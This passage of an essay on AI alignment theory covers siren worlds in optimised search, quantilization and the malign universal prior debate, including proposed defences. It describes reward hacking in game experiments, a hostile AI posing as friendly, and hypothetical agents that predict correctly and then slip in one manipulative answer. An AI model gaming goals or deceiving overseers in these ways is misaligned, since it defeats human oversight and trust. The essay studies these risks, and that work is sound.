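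It would be hard to ensure the proviso holds. A reader imagined that one of the choices is whether to buy shares in a small AI company, which years later builds an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. This AI reasons that it is more likely to exist if the inspector likes the futures that contain it, and it can impress an inspector with very little effort. The reader also described an inspector who sees a billboard in a picture of a random spot on Earth, with a persuasive argument for building the paperclip AI and instructions for doing so. The inspector follows them, so the AI gets built even though the decision under study was only which shoelace to lace first. To rule this out in advance, the deliberator would have to know what each choice leads to, which is what the search was meant to find out.

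Satisficing also depends on bad worlds being rare among the acceptable ones. Another reader thought that AIs whose makers had almost succeeded in giving them human values might be more common than those whose makers had fully succeeded. Worlds produced by the first kind could look like siren or marketing worlds. If such worlds made up one candidate in 10⁷ in the example, a random choice among the acceptable worlds would pick one about one time in 11, and so would stopping at the first acceptable world.

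A later commenter asked Armstrong whether he now saw the argument less as a case against optimizing and more as a case for modelling one's own uncertainty carefully. He largely agreed, but thought some pressure against optimizing might still be useful. A deliberator who knew that siren worlds outscore all good worlds could treat an extremely high score as evidence of a trick and reject the world. This would work until the search found siren worlds that scored just below the cut-off.

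### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor, who devised the rocket example, turned satisficing into a precise rule called quantilization while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as the actions a human might perform, weighted by likelihood. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

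If D(a) is the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, a quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q chooses a with probability at most D(a)/q. A 0.1-quantilizer, which picks from the top 10%, is therefore at most ten times as likely to cause any particular disaster as sampling from the distribution directly, and its expected harm is at most ten times as high. If siren worlds have a probability of 10⁻¹² in the trusted distribution, picking from the top millionth gives at most a 10⁻⁶ chance of choosing one, the same risk as choosing at random among the acceptable worlds in the example. With q = 10⁻¹², the bound is 1 and gives no protection.

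Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) sets out when such a guarantee holds. Carey splits the true value of an action into the part that the stated goal measures and a hidden part. If the hidden part is never positive and averages no worse than −k under the trusted distribution, a quantilizer's expected loss from it is at most k/q. If the hidden part can be positive but has a known upper limit, a weaker guarantee can still hold. Without such a limit the guarantee fails, because in the average, large hidden benefits in some actions may offset hidden harms in others, and the quantilizer may keep only the harmful actions.

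Carey also tested quantilizers that learned from human play in three computer games. In each game, an AI trained to maximize the stated goal found a way to score highly while playing badly, for instance by leaning forward and falling over instead of hopping. The quantilizers did better than this optimizer in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only in the hopping game, where the best one used the top 1% of the examples. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game, the only one where the guarantee applied in theory.

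A deliberator would also need a distribution of worlds it can trust. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, and raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. A distribution of worlds that human writers might describe would probably include few siren worlds, but it would leave out most of what the deliberator wanted an unlimited computer to discover. Drawing worlds by running random short programs would cover much more. However, once someone has defined the inspector, "the world this inspector would score highest" is a short description, so siren worlds might be far more common in such a sample than one in 10¹².

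Repeated use also weakens the protection. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a deliberator makes 12 choices in a row with a 0.1-quantilizer, each choice can make a bad option up to ten times as likely, so a particular disastrous sequence can become up to 10¹² times as likely. Long reflection would involve many more than 12 choices.

### Whether anyone would run such a search

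One reader of *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* objected that nobody has the computing power to simulate whole universes, and could not see how a siren world could seduce anyone without being simulated. The reader thought a hostile AI was more likely to pass itself off as friendly, because manipulating people might be easier than fighting them. Armstrong took the search seriously because Christiano's write-up has this problem, and because people may one day ask an AI to simulate the consequences of its choice, glance at the result and approve or reject it. The second case requires only an AI that chooses what to show, not a search through all possible worlds.

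The reader then asked why anyone would let an AI they didn't trust explore possible futures for them. Armstrong took this as another argument against getting useful work out of an AI that is confined but not friendly. That seems right for real AIs, but it is less of an answer for a hypothetical deliberator with enough computing power to run the search without any AI.

Christiano questioned whether the search would be more powerful than the evaluation, since in a hypothetical process that defines what is good, the deliberator can spend as much computing power on evaluating worlds as on finding them. Armstrong replied that a powerful search requires only a powerful AI, whereas an excellent evaluation requires a solution to the problem of specifying values. Christiano answered, correctly, that neither requires an AI in a hypothetical process. But evaluation is still harder, because the deliberator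 can write an exhaustive search in a few lines on their first day, while extra computing power improves the evaluation only once they know what to look for.

Another commenter said that, because of this problem, they had never considered a human's opinion of a world, seen through some defined window, to be a viable form of indirect normativity or an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes extrapolated volition as Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a very advanced AI should do what existing humans would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it does and understood themselves perfectly, to the extent that most of them would agree. Someone who knew everything the AI knew would know about the suffering in a siren world even if the window didn't show it. But the extrapolated person would have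 to consider all the arguments, including very persuasive bad ones, and somebody still has to specify how that person would learn so much without being misled. Armstrong replied to the commenter that satisficing and constrained search might make the window approach usable.

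## Asking a universal predictor: how hypotheses could contain manipulators

A deliberator who has given up searching for the best possible world can still ask for forecasts, such as what a careful friend would conclude after a year of study or how a policy would turn out. A predictor built on the universal prior, which gives shorter programs more weight, is appealing because it considers every computable explanation of the data and doesn't have to be designed for each subject. But Christiano argued in *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016) that agents inside some of those programs may control the predictions that matter most.

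### From short programs to interested agents

Christiano's example is a camera built in 2020. Its owners condition the universal prior on the camera's bits and use the predictions for decisions with large economic consequences. Short programs that print those bits would dominate the predictions. Such a program could state the laws of physics and a simple starting condition, simulate the whole universe, and follow instructions for finding the camera. This is much shorter than describing the Earth piece by piece. Someone who receives 10⁷ bits a second for 80 years takes in about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ bits, whereas the Earth contains about 10⁵¹ electrons, so a list of their states would be far longer than the data it had to explain. We will call a program honest if its output comes from the source the user had in mind and nobody inside it is trying to influence the user.

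Other short programs generate other universes. Christiano expects that Turing machines with only two to four internal states can probably run universes rich enough for life. Given enough time, some of that life may become intelligent, spread, and control most of what happens in its universe.

A program that simulates a universe also needs an output rule, which determines what it prints. One such rule is "print the state of this cell at regular intervals". *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. Anyone who could move iron to the Moon would control this program's predictions. This rule is too complicated for the program to have much weight in the predictor. But agents who understood their universe's physics could work out which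 output rules are simplest and take control of the places those rules read from. They could also write the same message in many places.

The agents would try to influence the prior because someone elsewhere may be using it to decide something they care about. In Christiano's account, they look through other universes for places where people rely on the prior. They choose one at random, favouring places where the decision matters to them and where the local version of the prior gives their own universe a lot of weight. They then work out what data the user there will have seen and write it out. Some agents might go on predicting accurately for ever, but Christiano thinks most would have some agenda and would at some point change a prediction to serve it.

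The user's own calculation includes the program, and therefore whatever the program's inhabitants decide to write, without any signal passing between the universes. The argument doesn't need every civilization to behave this way. If one in 1,000 does, the malign programs lose a factor of 1,000 in weight, as if they were about 10 bits longer.

### A good record and then one bad answer

A deliberator might use the predictor to forecast what a trusted friend would write after thinking about a question for a year. They first test it on 200 questions whose answers they already have, and it reproduces every answer exactly. Then they ask which of two definitions of a good future they should adopt. The friend would have written "the first, with reservations". The malign program, which gave the same 200 test answers as the honest one, now prints an argument for the second definition, imitating the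 friend's style and spelling mistakes.

The deliberator has no earlier error to make them suspicious. Their tests were evidence that the predictor could predict the friend, but the agents can do that too. Agents who can predict a year of someone's thinking can probably also work out which text would persuade the deliberator. Even a slightly wrong estimate of some risk, without any argument, might be enough to manipulate the deliberator, and it would look like any other estimate.

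One objection is that a program that predicts correctly for a while and then stops must be longer than one that keeps predicting correctly. Xu replies that this would be true if the change had to be written into the program. But a malign program only sets up a universe. The plan to deceive arises later in that universe's history, as farming and writing presumably did, and adds nothing to the program's length.

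The universal prior limits how often the predictor can make large errors. If an honest program of 600 bits prints the true data, the product of the probabilities the predictor gives to the true bits never falls below 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. Each time the predictor gives the truth a chance of only one in a million, or about 2⁻²⁰, that product shrinks by a factor of about 2²⁰. The predictor can therefore make at most 30 errors that bad, however long the data run.

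A commenter on Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) found a bound of this kind reassuring. Another replied that a program with goals can wait as long as it needs to before making its false prediction, or can make false predictions about options that nobody will try. The reply is right in the deliberator's case, because the bound limits the number of errors but not their timing, and it covers only predictions that someone later checks against the truth. If the deliberator adopts the second definition and never finds out what the friend would have written, the error never counts against the program that made it.

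### Why the malign program might be shorter

The shortest program that outputs data from our universe could do so by simulating a different universe. Xu compares this to programming in an awkward language that deletes each letter of a command unless the programmer types that letter ten times in a row. The shortest way to write almost any long program in this language is to spell out one command, which means "run the following text as ordinary Python", and write the rest in Python. The shortest programs therefore lack any safety features that the awkward language has and Python doesn't.

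In the same way, a program might generate a simple universe and leave its inhabitants to work out what our data look like. The honest program has to specify where in its universe the data lie, which means picking out one device on one planet and stating how to read its memory. The agents look for important places themselves, so the malign program doesn't have to describe one from scratch. Here is a comparison with invented numbers:

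| Part of the description | Honest program | Malign program |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 150 bits | 150 bits |
| Finding and reading the data directly | 450 bits | – |
| An output rule the agents can control | – | 100 bits |
| Agents who choose to do this | – | 10 bits |
| This user's data, among all the data the agents target | – | 320 bits |
| Total | 600 bits | 580 bits |

The malign program is 20 bits shorter, so the odds in its favour are 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. If the output rule took 140 bits instead of 100, the malign program would be 620 bits long and the odds would be about a million to one against it. If the honest program were 600 bits and the malign one 601, the malign program would still have a third of the weight. The weights of separate programs also add up, so a million different malign programs of 620 bits that gave the same crucial answer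 would together have about as much weight as one honest program of 600 bits.

The saving in the last row comes from what Christiano calls the anthropic update. The agents assume that someone is using the prior for something important, and ignore the places where nobody is. If only one place in a quadrillion holds data worth influencing, this saves about 50 bits. Xu guesses that a given civilization would care about only one universe in a million to one in a billion, because only those use a version of the prior that favours it. This would save 20 to 30 bits. Considering only the one decision in 1,000 that matters would save another 10.

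The length of the shortest description of a universe with agents in it is also a guess. Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. He allows about 4 bytes for the rule, 8 for a starting pattern in a square of 8 by 8 cells and 2 for the output rule, rounds the total to 16 bytes, and gives a range of 10 to 1,000. He thinks the observations leading up to an important decision would contain at least a million bytes of information. But nobody has shown that any of the 2⁶⁴ possible 8-by-8 starting patterns leads to intelligent life.

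Christiano estimates that, ignoring programs that do nothing interesting, the agents' initial share of the prior could plausibly exceed one in a million or one in a billion. He argues that hardly any rival explanation of the data could start with a share that large. He also expects the agents' share to grow as data come in, because they are trying to match the true distribution of data behind important decisions, and on average no other predictor can do better at that. This average is over everyone who uses the prior for something important, so another predictor might still do better for a particular deliberator.

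Nobody has measured any of these quantities. The result depends on small differences between large numbers, and just choosing a different universal machine can change a program's length by more than 20 bits.

### Whether the agents could know what they were printing

In *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Michael Cohen disputes this argument. He considers Turing machines that keep their universe on work tapes and print to a separate output tape, which they never read. The inhabitants can study everything on the work tapes, but they can't learn from it what is on the output tape. For every machine that prints a 1 under some condition, an equally likely machine prints a 0 and is otherwise identical. In one of Cohen's examples, a machine has 80 output instructions with three possible settings each, so there are 3⁸⁰, or about 10³⁸, equally likely ways the inhabitants'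 universe might be producing output. He concludes that they couldn't send a precise message however clever they were.

Christiano replied that the manipulators only have to succeed in some of the programs that contain them. Suppose they write 1s and 0s as photons of two different frequencies. If a program's output rule reads the frequencies the wrong way round, its output will have the 1s and 0s swapped, and the user's first observations will eliminate it. Programs whose rules read the frequencies correctly will survive. The honest program also needs an output rule that gets its 1s and 0s the right way round, so this uncertainty puts both at the same disadvantage.

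On this view, the key comparison is between the weight on output rules that the agents can influence and the weight on rules that happen to read one camera on Earth. Reading the camera's data might mean tracking the magnetization of part of a hard drive as it moves through space. The agents can make their message far easier to find, for example by writing it in clumps of matter the size of stars or by building a quadrillion cameras. Christiano admits that the agents would live later in history than the camera's owners, in a universe with more to search through, but he thinks this disadvantage is tiny.

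This seems to me a good answer to the point about reversed outputs, though Cohen had a second argument that survives it. If the anthropic update is such an advantage, a program could make it directly. It would sample from the universal prior restricted to strings that matter to important decision-makers, with no agents who might later change the answer. Cohen gave rough estimates of both costs, along with the range in which he was 50% confident his estimate would fall if he thought about it for another hour:

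| What the program has to specify | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 bits | 10–50 |
| The output has not yet begun | 18 bits | 10–30 |
| The agents guess well about what they can control | 40 bits | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate important data | 15 bits | 8–35 |
| They later change a prediction | 5 bits | 1–12 |
| Total with agents | 96 bits | |
| The anthropic update made directly | 30 bits | 18–100 |

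A gap of 66 bits means odds of about 7 × 10¹⁹ to 1 for the harmless program. Cohen later lowered the third estimate to 25 bits, which cuts the odds to about 2 × 10¹⁵ to 1. Christiano thought the opposite. A program could scan many worlds for any conspicuous pattern that agents had made to be found, and he expected such a pattern to be easier to describe than "an important prediction". He also noted that the 20 bits for the agents' two decisions imply that only one civilization in a million would try, which he found surprisingly low but not indefensible. Cohen's preliminary guess was that the two kinds of scan were within 8 to 15 bits of each other, but he and Christiano did not resolve the disagreement.

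Cohen also doubted that the agents would want to change a prediction. If they believed that someone was running their universe only because its output matched some data, a wrong bit would end their world, so most would prefer to leave the output alone. Christiano answered that he had in mind people who reason about the universal prior in the abstract, and that nobody would be running all those programs. He acknowledged that the agents would then need a reason to care about influencing someone who only imagines them. If no civilization reasons like that, the argument fails. Their motivation was his main remaining uncertainty. A deliberator with an unlimited computer might run the programs in full, up to some limit, which would give the agents a more ordinary reason to care about what they print.

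### Costs and rivals

A critic argued in 2018 that the agents would decide the project took too much computing power. They would have to simulate many kinds of universe to learn where people use the prior, and they would gain very little, because agents with opposite values from similar universes would compete for the same influence. They might prefer to use the computing power to simulate happy lives.

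Christiano replied that manipulators could do most of the work once and use the result in many places. On rivals, he argued that if few civilizations try to manipulate the prior, each one that does gains a lot, so the effort is worthwhile. If so many try that the gains become small, manipulators already hold most of the weight. The critic accepted this. Christiano conceded that the prior might be harmless for real data if the predictions depended heavily on exact historical detail and simulating that detail took a great deal of computation.

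Rivals might also cancel one another out. Xu thinks this unlikely, because a program's weight falls so quickly with its length that one simple universe may dominate a given version of the prior. Even 100 equally influential universes could share the gains if each acted with a probability of 1%. Each would lose about 7 bits, or a factor of 100, which matters little to a program with a big enough lead. If the malign programs start with odds of 1,000 to 1 over the honest one, they would still have odds of 10 to 1, or 91% of the weight.

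Even if manipulators pushing in opposite directions cancelled out, the deliberator wouldn't necessarily get an accurate forecast. Suppose the true risk of some disaster is 30%. If half the manipulators push the forecast to 0% and the other half push it to 100%, the deliberator sees a forecast of 50%.

Civilizations everywhere might also notice the problem and stop using the prior for decisions, which would leave nobody to influence. Xu notes that there would still be someone to influence if civilizations in even a few universes failed to notice, or gained so much computing power that they started using a close approximation of the prior before anyone had thought about the danger. A deliberator with an unlimited computer would be in that second position.

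### Agents who cannot compute the prior

In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist objects that agents inside programs couldn't use their influence over the universal prior, because no program can compute it. To decide what to print, the agents have to know how the user will respond, and the user's response depends on the prior. The agents could instead study universes where people use a computable substitute. But a substitute that works well in practice would favour fast programs, and a program that has to run a whole universe before it prints anything is very slow. The agents could therefore influence only users of the exact prior, whose responses they couldn't predict.

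Self-simulation makes this worse. If a universe simulates a user whose predictor runs that same universe, it contains a slower copy of itself, which contains a still slower one. By the time the agents' simulation reached the moment when the predictor reads their message, that moment would be far in their own past.

Several commenters replied that understanding a process doesn't require running it. An expert competing with nine others to advise a government can guess how officials will choose among them without building a copy of the government. A chess program has to account for an opponent who is anticipating its moves, but it can play well even if it treats the moves deep in its search as random. nostalgebraist was not convinced that such shortcuts carry over, because each layer of approximation affects the one above it and nobody has shown that the errors stay small.

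Christiano has worked on a possible way around the paradox, called a reflective oracle. It can answer questions about programs that consult the oracle itself, because it can randomize its answer when no fixed answer would be consistent. One commenter suspected that a message sent with its help would be noise, because agents who can see their own future can always do the opposite of what they see. Another thought the message could carry plenty of information. If the agents have 2¹⁰⁰ possible actions and only two of them are consistent, the oracle leaves one bit undecided and the other 99 carry information.

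The deliberator, who can only approximate the prior, might run every program of up to 600 bits for T steps each, which takes up to about 2⁶⁰¹ × T steps in total. No program inside this predictor could simulate it, because each has only T steps. The agents would have to reason about its answers instead. In the case of the trusted friend, though, they would need to know the friend's first 200 answers and what they wanted the next one to be, not the predictor's exact probabilities. The objection makes it doubtful that agents could find every important decision and judge its consequences in detail, but I don't think it rules out influence over a conspicuous decision. One commenter who largely agreed with nostalgebraist faulted the hypothetical rather than the argument, since everything depends on how the user gets access to the prior and what kind of approximation it is.

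### Simulations and sound reasoning

Xu regards the universal prior as a very strange way to reason, but a review published with his post rejects the implication that a more sensible predictor might avoid the problem. In its fable, wizards summon an enormously intelligent being to save their world. The being wonders why it is itself rather than, say, a village milkmaid. It works out that many simple universes contain civilizations that would want to simulate exactly its point of view, concludes that such a civilization is its true summoner, and starts doing what that civilization wants.

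According to the review, the attack requires a reasoner that prefers simple explanations and is clever enough to work out what kinds of civilization simple universes tend to produce. The reasoner must also be Cartesian, meaning that its hypotheses directly describe its own inputs and outputs rather than treating it as a physical part of the world. A Cartesian hypothesis needs a bridge rule to identify which events in the universe are the reasoner's observations. The bridge rule for the real world is long, but simulators can arrange their universe so that its bridge rule is short. If this is right, replacing the universal prior with another predictor that favours simple explanations won't remove the danger.

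A commenter objected that no argument about simulators would persuade a normal person to stab their family, and suggested building a machine that stops when its motives conflict. The reviewer answered that a machine that stopped at every slight conflict would never do anything, and that if it tolerated small conflicts, the malign hypotheses would dominate, because they look astronomically more probable than the truth to a Cartesian reasoner.

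David Matolcsi goes further in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), which tells the story without mentioning program lengths until the end. Humanity asks an honest, superintelligent oracle whether, in ten years, its president will approve of having gone to war with some neighbouring aliens, or of having given them the territory they demand. On ordinary evidence, war is the better choice. But the oracle reasons that simulations of oracles at such moments, which take little compute, probably far outnumber the real moments, and that whoever runs them probably has values closer to the aliens' than to ours. It therefore expects to see an approving president only if humanity gives in, and it says so. The universal prior gives weight to the simulators because their universe is simple, whereas the oracle in the story does so because their simulations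 are numerous.

Matolcsi thinks two things went wrong. The oracle and the humans should not have the same opinion about simulations, since a farmer on the border can reasonably think that nobody would simulate a farmer's life in detail just to fool an oracle. More importantly, the humans asked for a probability when they needed an expected value. Suppose the oracle is 99% sure it is in a simulation, and the choice affects one unit of value in a simulation but a million in reality. The real case then contributes 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 to the calculation and the simulated case contributes 0.99, so the humans should base their choice almost entirely on what would happen if the situation were real.

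This reply is strong for someone who can weigh the cases separately, but a universal predictor gives its user a single probability that combines them. Weighting the cases also requires knowing which one counts as real, and the deliberator is a hypothetical person.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* explains why Wyeth came to see the weight the universal prior gives to simulators as partly a mistake, and one that others could exploit. He used to think there was no attack, because if the prior is right to assign high probability to simulators interfering, we should too. He credits several conversations, particularly one with Sam Eisenstat, with changing his mind. We know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it, but the universal prior doesn't include that information. It doesn't favor data from a robot's camera over data from the inside of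 a star, so a hypothesis needs extra bits to explain why the data come from a machine that makes decisions. A hypothesis with simulators who care only about decision-makers can explain this in fewer bits. A reasoner who already knew it was running on a computer wouldn't need the explanation.

His post also quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, a researcher who had answered an earlier rebuttal of his. Predictoria is a universe where someone relies on the prior, and Adversaria is one whose inhabitants simulate Predictoria. For simplicity, both have the same laws of physics. If K stands for the length of the shortest description, then the two hypotheses cost

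K(laws) + K(Predictoria's start, given the laws) + K(location of the user)

and

K(laws) + K(Adversaria's start, given the laws) + K(location of one simulation).

The first terms are equal, and the others may be roughly equal too, since Adversaria's technology develops from its starting conditions and needs no separate description. If so, each simulation weighs about as much as the real Predictoria, and a trillion of them together outweigh it by a trillion to one, or about 40 bits.

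Wyeth still lists many obstacles. Adversaria has to be simple and has to produce intelligent life fairly early, since very late times may take many bits to specify. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about other mathematical universes, have computing power to spare, and perhaps coordinate with rivals they can't easily reason about. Predictoria must be computable, preferably simple, and able to reason about Adversaria. Every important moment that passes without interference also counts against the simulation hypothesis. Wei Dai replies to this last point that simulators can end a simulation soon after interfering and start a new one from an undisturbed copy. Wyeth thinks the predictor would still learn eventually, though perhaps only after many years, and guesses that the prior is probably not malign "in practice".

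Some of Wyeth's readers wondered whether a better decision theory would solve the problem by having the agent refuse to do what simulators want, which would leave them no reason to simulate it. Others replied that the agent has to rely on its prior to work out what situation it is in, and that it couldn't tell a belief planted by a malign hypothesis from any other belief. *Malign Prior Arguments*, a LessWrong index of the debate last edited in February 2026, lists nothing newer than Wyeth's post. None of these exchanges produced a measured value for the constants.

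### Two places where the prior enters

The deliberator can avoid one use of the prior by never running a universal predictor. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a typical use, in which people ask an inductor to predict what a human in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. In a proposal like Christiano's from 2012, the deliberator might test such a predictor on earlier cases, then run it to skip the year of thinking.

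The other use occurs in the search for the brain model H, before the deliberator exists, if that search favours short programs. The search can select a malign program that reproduces the brain data. This program then receives the texts on the deliberator's terminal and returns whatever responses its inhabitants choose. The brain data contain no responses to those texts, so nothing in the definition can show that the program's responses are wrong. The program has replaced the deliberator, who therefore can't take precautions either.

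A malign program's influence also depends on how the definition chooses a model. If the malign program is one bit shorter than the honest one, a predictor that mixes programs by weight gives it twice the honest program's weight, while a rule that selects the single shortest program would let it control the entire deliberation.

Xu discusses a desperate version of this approach, in which humanity uses the universal prior to construct a utility function that will control the whole future. Few decisions would be more attractive for outside agents to influence, so he expects the utility function to represent the values of some simulated universe. It might still partly reflect human values if civilizations in different universes can bargain by reasoning about one another.

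### Corrupting beliefs about causes

Yudkowsky describes a related danger in Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*. Some designs make an AI care about whatever caused its sense data. For example, an AI might treat certain keystrokes as instructions, identify the programmers who typed them, and try to do what those programmers really wanted. A distant superintelligence could simulate many AIs that this one cannot tell apart from itself. The AI would then conclude that it is probably in a simulation and that the "programmers" behind the keystrokes are whatever the superintelligence has put there.

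In Christiano's argument, the user receives a wrong prediction. In Yudkowsky's, the AI can predict every keystroke correctly, and the damage comes from a change in its beliefs about what causes them. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require the universal prior, but it has three conditions: the AI reasons about the causes of its observations, it expects distant superintelligences to care about its future and to act on the logical connection between their choices and its model of them, and its goals refer to something that such beliefs can change. Defining the deliberator as "the person whose brain produced this scan" would meet the third condition, since an AI that believed a simulator had produced the scan might look for the wrong person's conclusions.

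Yudkowsky mainly recommends keeping an AI from thinking about distant superintelligences at all, unless it is meant to act with full autonomy. Christiano, commenting on the page, called it futile to keep such thoughts from a sophisticated AI if humans can have them, though he was optimistic about more straightforward precautions. He distinguished a weak form of the problem, in which the AI makes a few errors that people then correct, from a strong form, in which it is so sure of being simulated that it could make tens of thousands of errors. He saw the strong form as a failure to learn, because after wrongly predicting interference a hundred times, the AI ought to have noticed that it wasn't in a simulation.

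A commenter on the page questioned whether this belief would be an error. Simulating an early AI takes very little compute, so a distant superintelligence might actually run the million copies if the AI could detect a bluff. Nearly all the AIs with those observations would then be in simulations, and a safeguard that removed only false beliefs would not remove this one.

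## Making a predictor safe to consult: a human in a sealed room

A deliberator who knows that agents inside some hypotheses could manipulate a predictor may still want its forecasts, and could try to repair it. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* works through a series of such repairs in its case of the human in a sealed room. An inductor, a program that predicts how a sequence of data will continue, receives bits from a sensor and must predict the next bits, which the human will write after a year's thought. Suppose the question is the one about erasing memories of grief.

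### An inductor that knows it is a machine

The post starts from the anthropic update, which agents inside a hypothesis can make but the universal prior cannot. It suggests that large convolutional neural networks would have the same problem, because they can run Conway's Game of Life and so could contain agents. The post proposes using a naturalized inductor instead, which treats itself as a machine somewhere in the universe and works out what usually comes next for machines that have received the same data.

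But aliens could also build naturalized inductors, guess what data the humans' inductor has seen, and feed each of their own the same data followed by a manipulative text. If they build 999 inductors for every one that humans build, an inductor that cannot tell whether humans or aliens built it will assign a 99.9% probability to the manipulative text coming next.

Perhaps the humans could exclude inductors whose data come from simulated people. The aliens could then run real planets as zoos, with people and a history like ours, and use nanobots to influence what the human in the room writes. A test for simulations would not exclude these planets.

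A natural Earth may still differ from a zoo in how much of the universe its people will influence, so the next repair weights each inductor by the importance of the decisions that depend on it. If one natural Earth will influence a billion units of the future and each of 999 zoos will influence one unit, the natural Earth gets more than 99.999% of the weight. However, the aliens could give every zoo access to a worthless region of space that the weighting counts as a billion units. The natural Earth's share would then fall to 0.1%. To prevent this, the designers have to know which parts of the universe matter before they can trust the inductor about anything. The post is pessimistic about doing so, as was Christiano. It would be harder still for a deliberator, who is consulting the predictor to find out what matters.

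One commenter replied that nobody has to write the weighting by hand, since an agent with the correct utility function will automatically care most about the cases where its choices have the largest effects. The commenter acknowledged that the same problem then arises in learning the utility function. If the agent learns it by watching a human teacher, aliens who can corrupt its predictions about the teacher can corrupt the utility function too.

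### Charging for running time

The last repair in the post favours hypotheses that need little computation. Predicting one person in a room shouldn't require modelling a galaxy full of zoos, so it might help to use a speed prior, which penalizes a program's running time as well as its length. A mild version adds one bit each time the running time doubles. Suppose the invented programs from the universal-prior example, an honest one of 600 bits and a malign one of 580, run for 10²⁰ and 10³⁰ steps respectively. The running-time penalties are about 66 and 100 bits, which bring the totals to about 666 and 680, so the odds are now about 10,000 to 1 in favour of the honest program.

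According to the post, this would probably not work, because the malign program doesn't have to simulate the aliens. It could reason in general terms about how likely Earth is to be in a zoo. If that reasoning took only 10²² steps and the program were no longer than before, its total would drop to about 653 bits and the odds would be about 10,000 to 1 in its favour. A commenter asked how such a program could know what the aliens would write without simulating them. The question is fair, because it is much easier to conclude that someone would interfere than to work out the text they would send. But a yes-or-no answer about memory erasure is only one bit, which general reasoning might be enough to supply.

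A harsher penalty has a clearer effect but a much bigger drawback. If every step multiplies a program's weight by 0.999, a faithful simulation of the human that runs for 10¹⁵ steps loses as much weight as if it were 1.4 trillion bits longer. A fast program that stored the human's past answers in a trillion-bit table would outweigh it but be useless on new questions. The post mentions an extreme case that Christiano thought was probably benign, a neural network that needs separate parameters for every step of its computation.

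It also matters which computation the penalty covers. One version Cohen proposed penalized running a model of the world but not the earlier computation that produced the model's description. Christiano pointed out that a program could use the unpenalized stage to compute its predictions in advance and store them in a table, which would add only a few bits to the program's length. Cohen agreed and suggested a version that penalizes every step.

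People with ordinary computers might adopt a speed prior just to save time, without having heard of malign hypotheses. A deliberator with an unlimited computer has no need to save time, and to choose how heavily to penalize slow programs, they would need some idea of how fast the malign programs are.

### Telling the predictor how people will use it

The commenter who raised the problem of learning from a teacher also suggested letting hypotheses refer to the inductor's own source code, which would add almost nothing to their length. "Find the place where this code is running and read its input" would then be a short instruction. In the invented example, the honest program used 450 bits to find and read the data, and the malign one used 320 to pick out the same user. If referring to the source code let each program do this in 200 bits, the totals would be 350 and 460, and the honest program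 would win easily. The commenter wanted only to bring the honest hypothesis into the same range as its rivals, and expected some other method to handle the remaining uncertainty.

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has worked on a more thorough change. AXRP's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) explains that infra-Bayesianism replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them, and chooses the action whose worst expected result across the set is best. In the physicalist version, hypotheses don't need bridge rules, so a malign hypothesis cannot have an advantage because its bridge rule is shorter.

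Kosoy expects this to remove the astronomical advantage of malign hypotheses, but not the hypotheses themselves. Christiano agreed that it removes one advantage, but thought malign hypotheses would keep another, because their inhabitants concentrate on influential decisions. He pointed out that methods that wait for high confidence fail once malign hypotheses hold more than 99.9999999% of the probability, so these methods work only if the honest hypothesis is within about 30 bits of the malign ones. Kosoy replied that without bridge rules only the laws of physics remain to be explained, and asked what a malign hypothesis could explain about them that the true one could not. Kosoy also suspected that some theorem would make the user's beliefs and the AI's converge, but had no proof or exact statement of it.

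Cohen and Hutter (2025), however, think the predictor needs no such repair. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they restate Cohen's earlier argument that a hypothesis could sample important worlds directly, without any aliens. They add that if the version with aliens were simpler, we should conclude that something like Descartes's demon has been feeding us our observations. This reply is weaker if Wyeth is right that the universal prior leaves out something we know about ourselves, because we could then reject the demon while the predictor accepted it. Cohen and Hutter also point out that picking out one place on Earth is just as hard for the aliens as it is for a hypothesis without them.

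Conditioning on true information should improve the predictions, so this kind of repair loses little predictive power if the designers get it right, but the predictor may be confidently mistaken if they don't. The drawback of using a set of distributions is that the answer may be only a range. For example, if the honest hypothesis gives "yes" a probability of 30% and a malign one gives it 90%, the deliberator may learn only that the probability is between 30% and 90%.

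Christiano was scared of trying to write down the right prior, because an attacker could exploit any gap left in it. Kosoy was more hopeful, arguing that attackers who evolved in universes that a biased prior favours will tend to share the bias. They will therefore aim at other universes like their own and have less to gain from ours. Either way, a deliberator is unlikely to fix the prior by luck, because they must know what advantage the attackers have before they can remove it.

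### Hypotheses from a trusted reasoner

The deliberator could instead write every hypothesis themselves. They might write 1,000 models of the human in the room that differ in how much weight the human gives to liberty, honesty and relief from pain. The predictor would then adjust the probability of each model as evidence comes in. The list will contain no alien civilization unless the deliberator adds one. Writing such a list is much easier than filtering simulators out of the set of all possible programs, because nobody knows how to specify that filter formally.

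The drawback is that the list may not contain a good model. Suppose the human answers "yes" to 70% of questions of a certain kind, and the only two models on the list put the figure at 50% and 95%. After 200 questions with 140 yeses, the odds in favour of the 50% model are more than 10²⁰ to 1. The predictor now assigns almost all its probability to a figure that is wrong by 20 percentage points, and further evidence will increase that probability.

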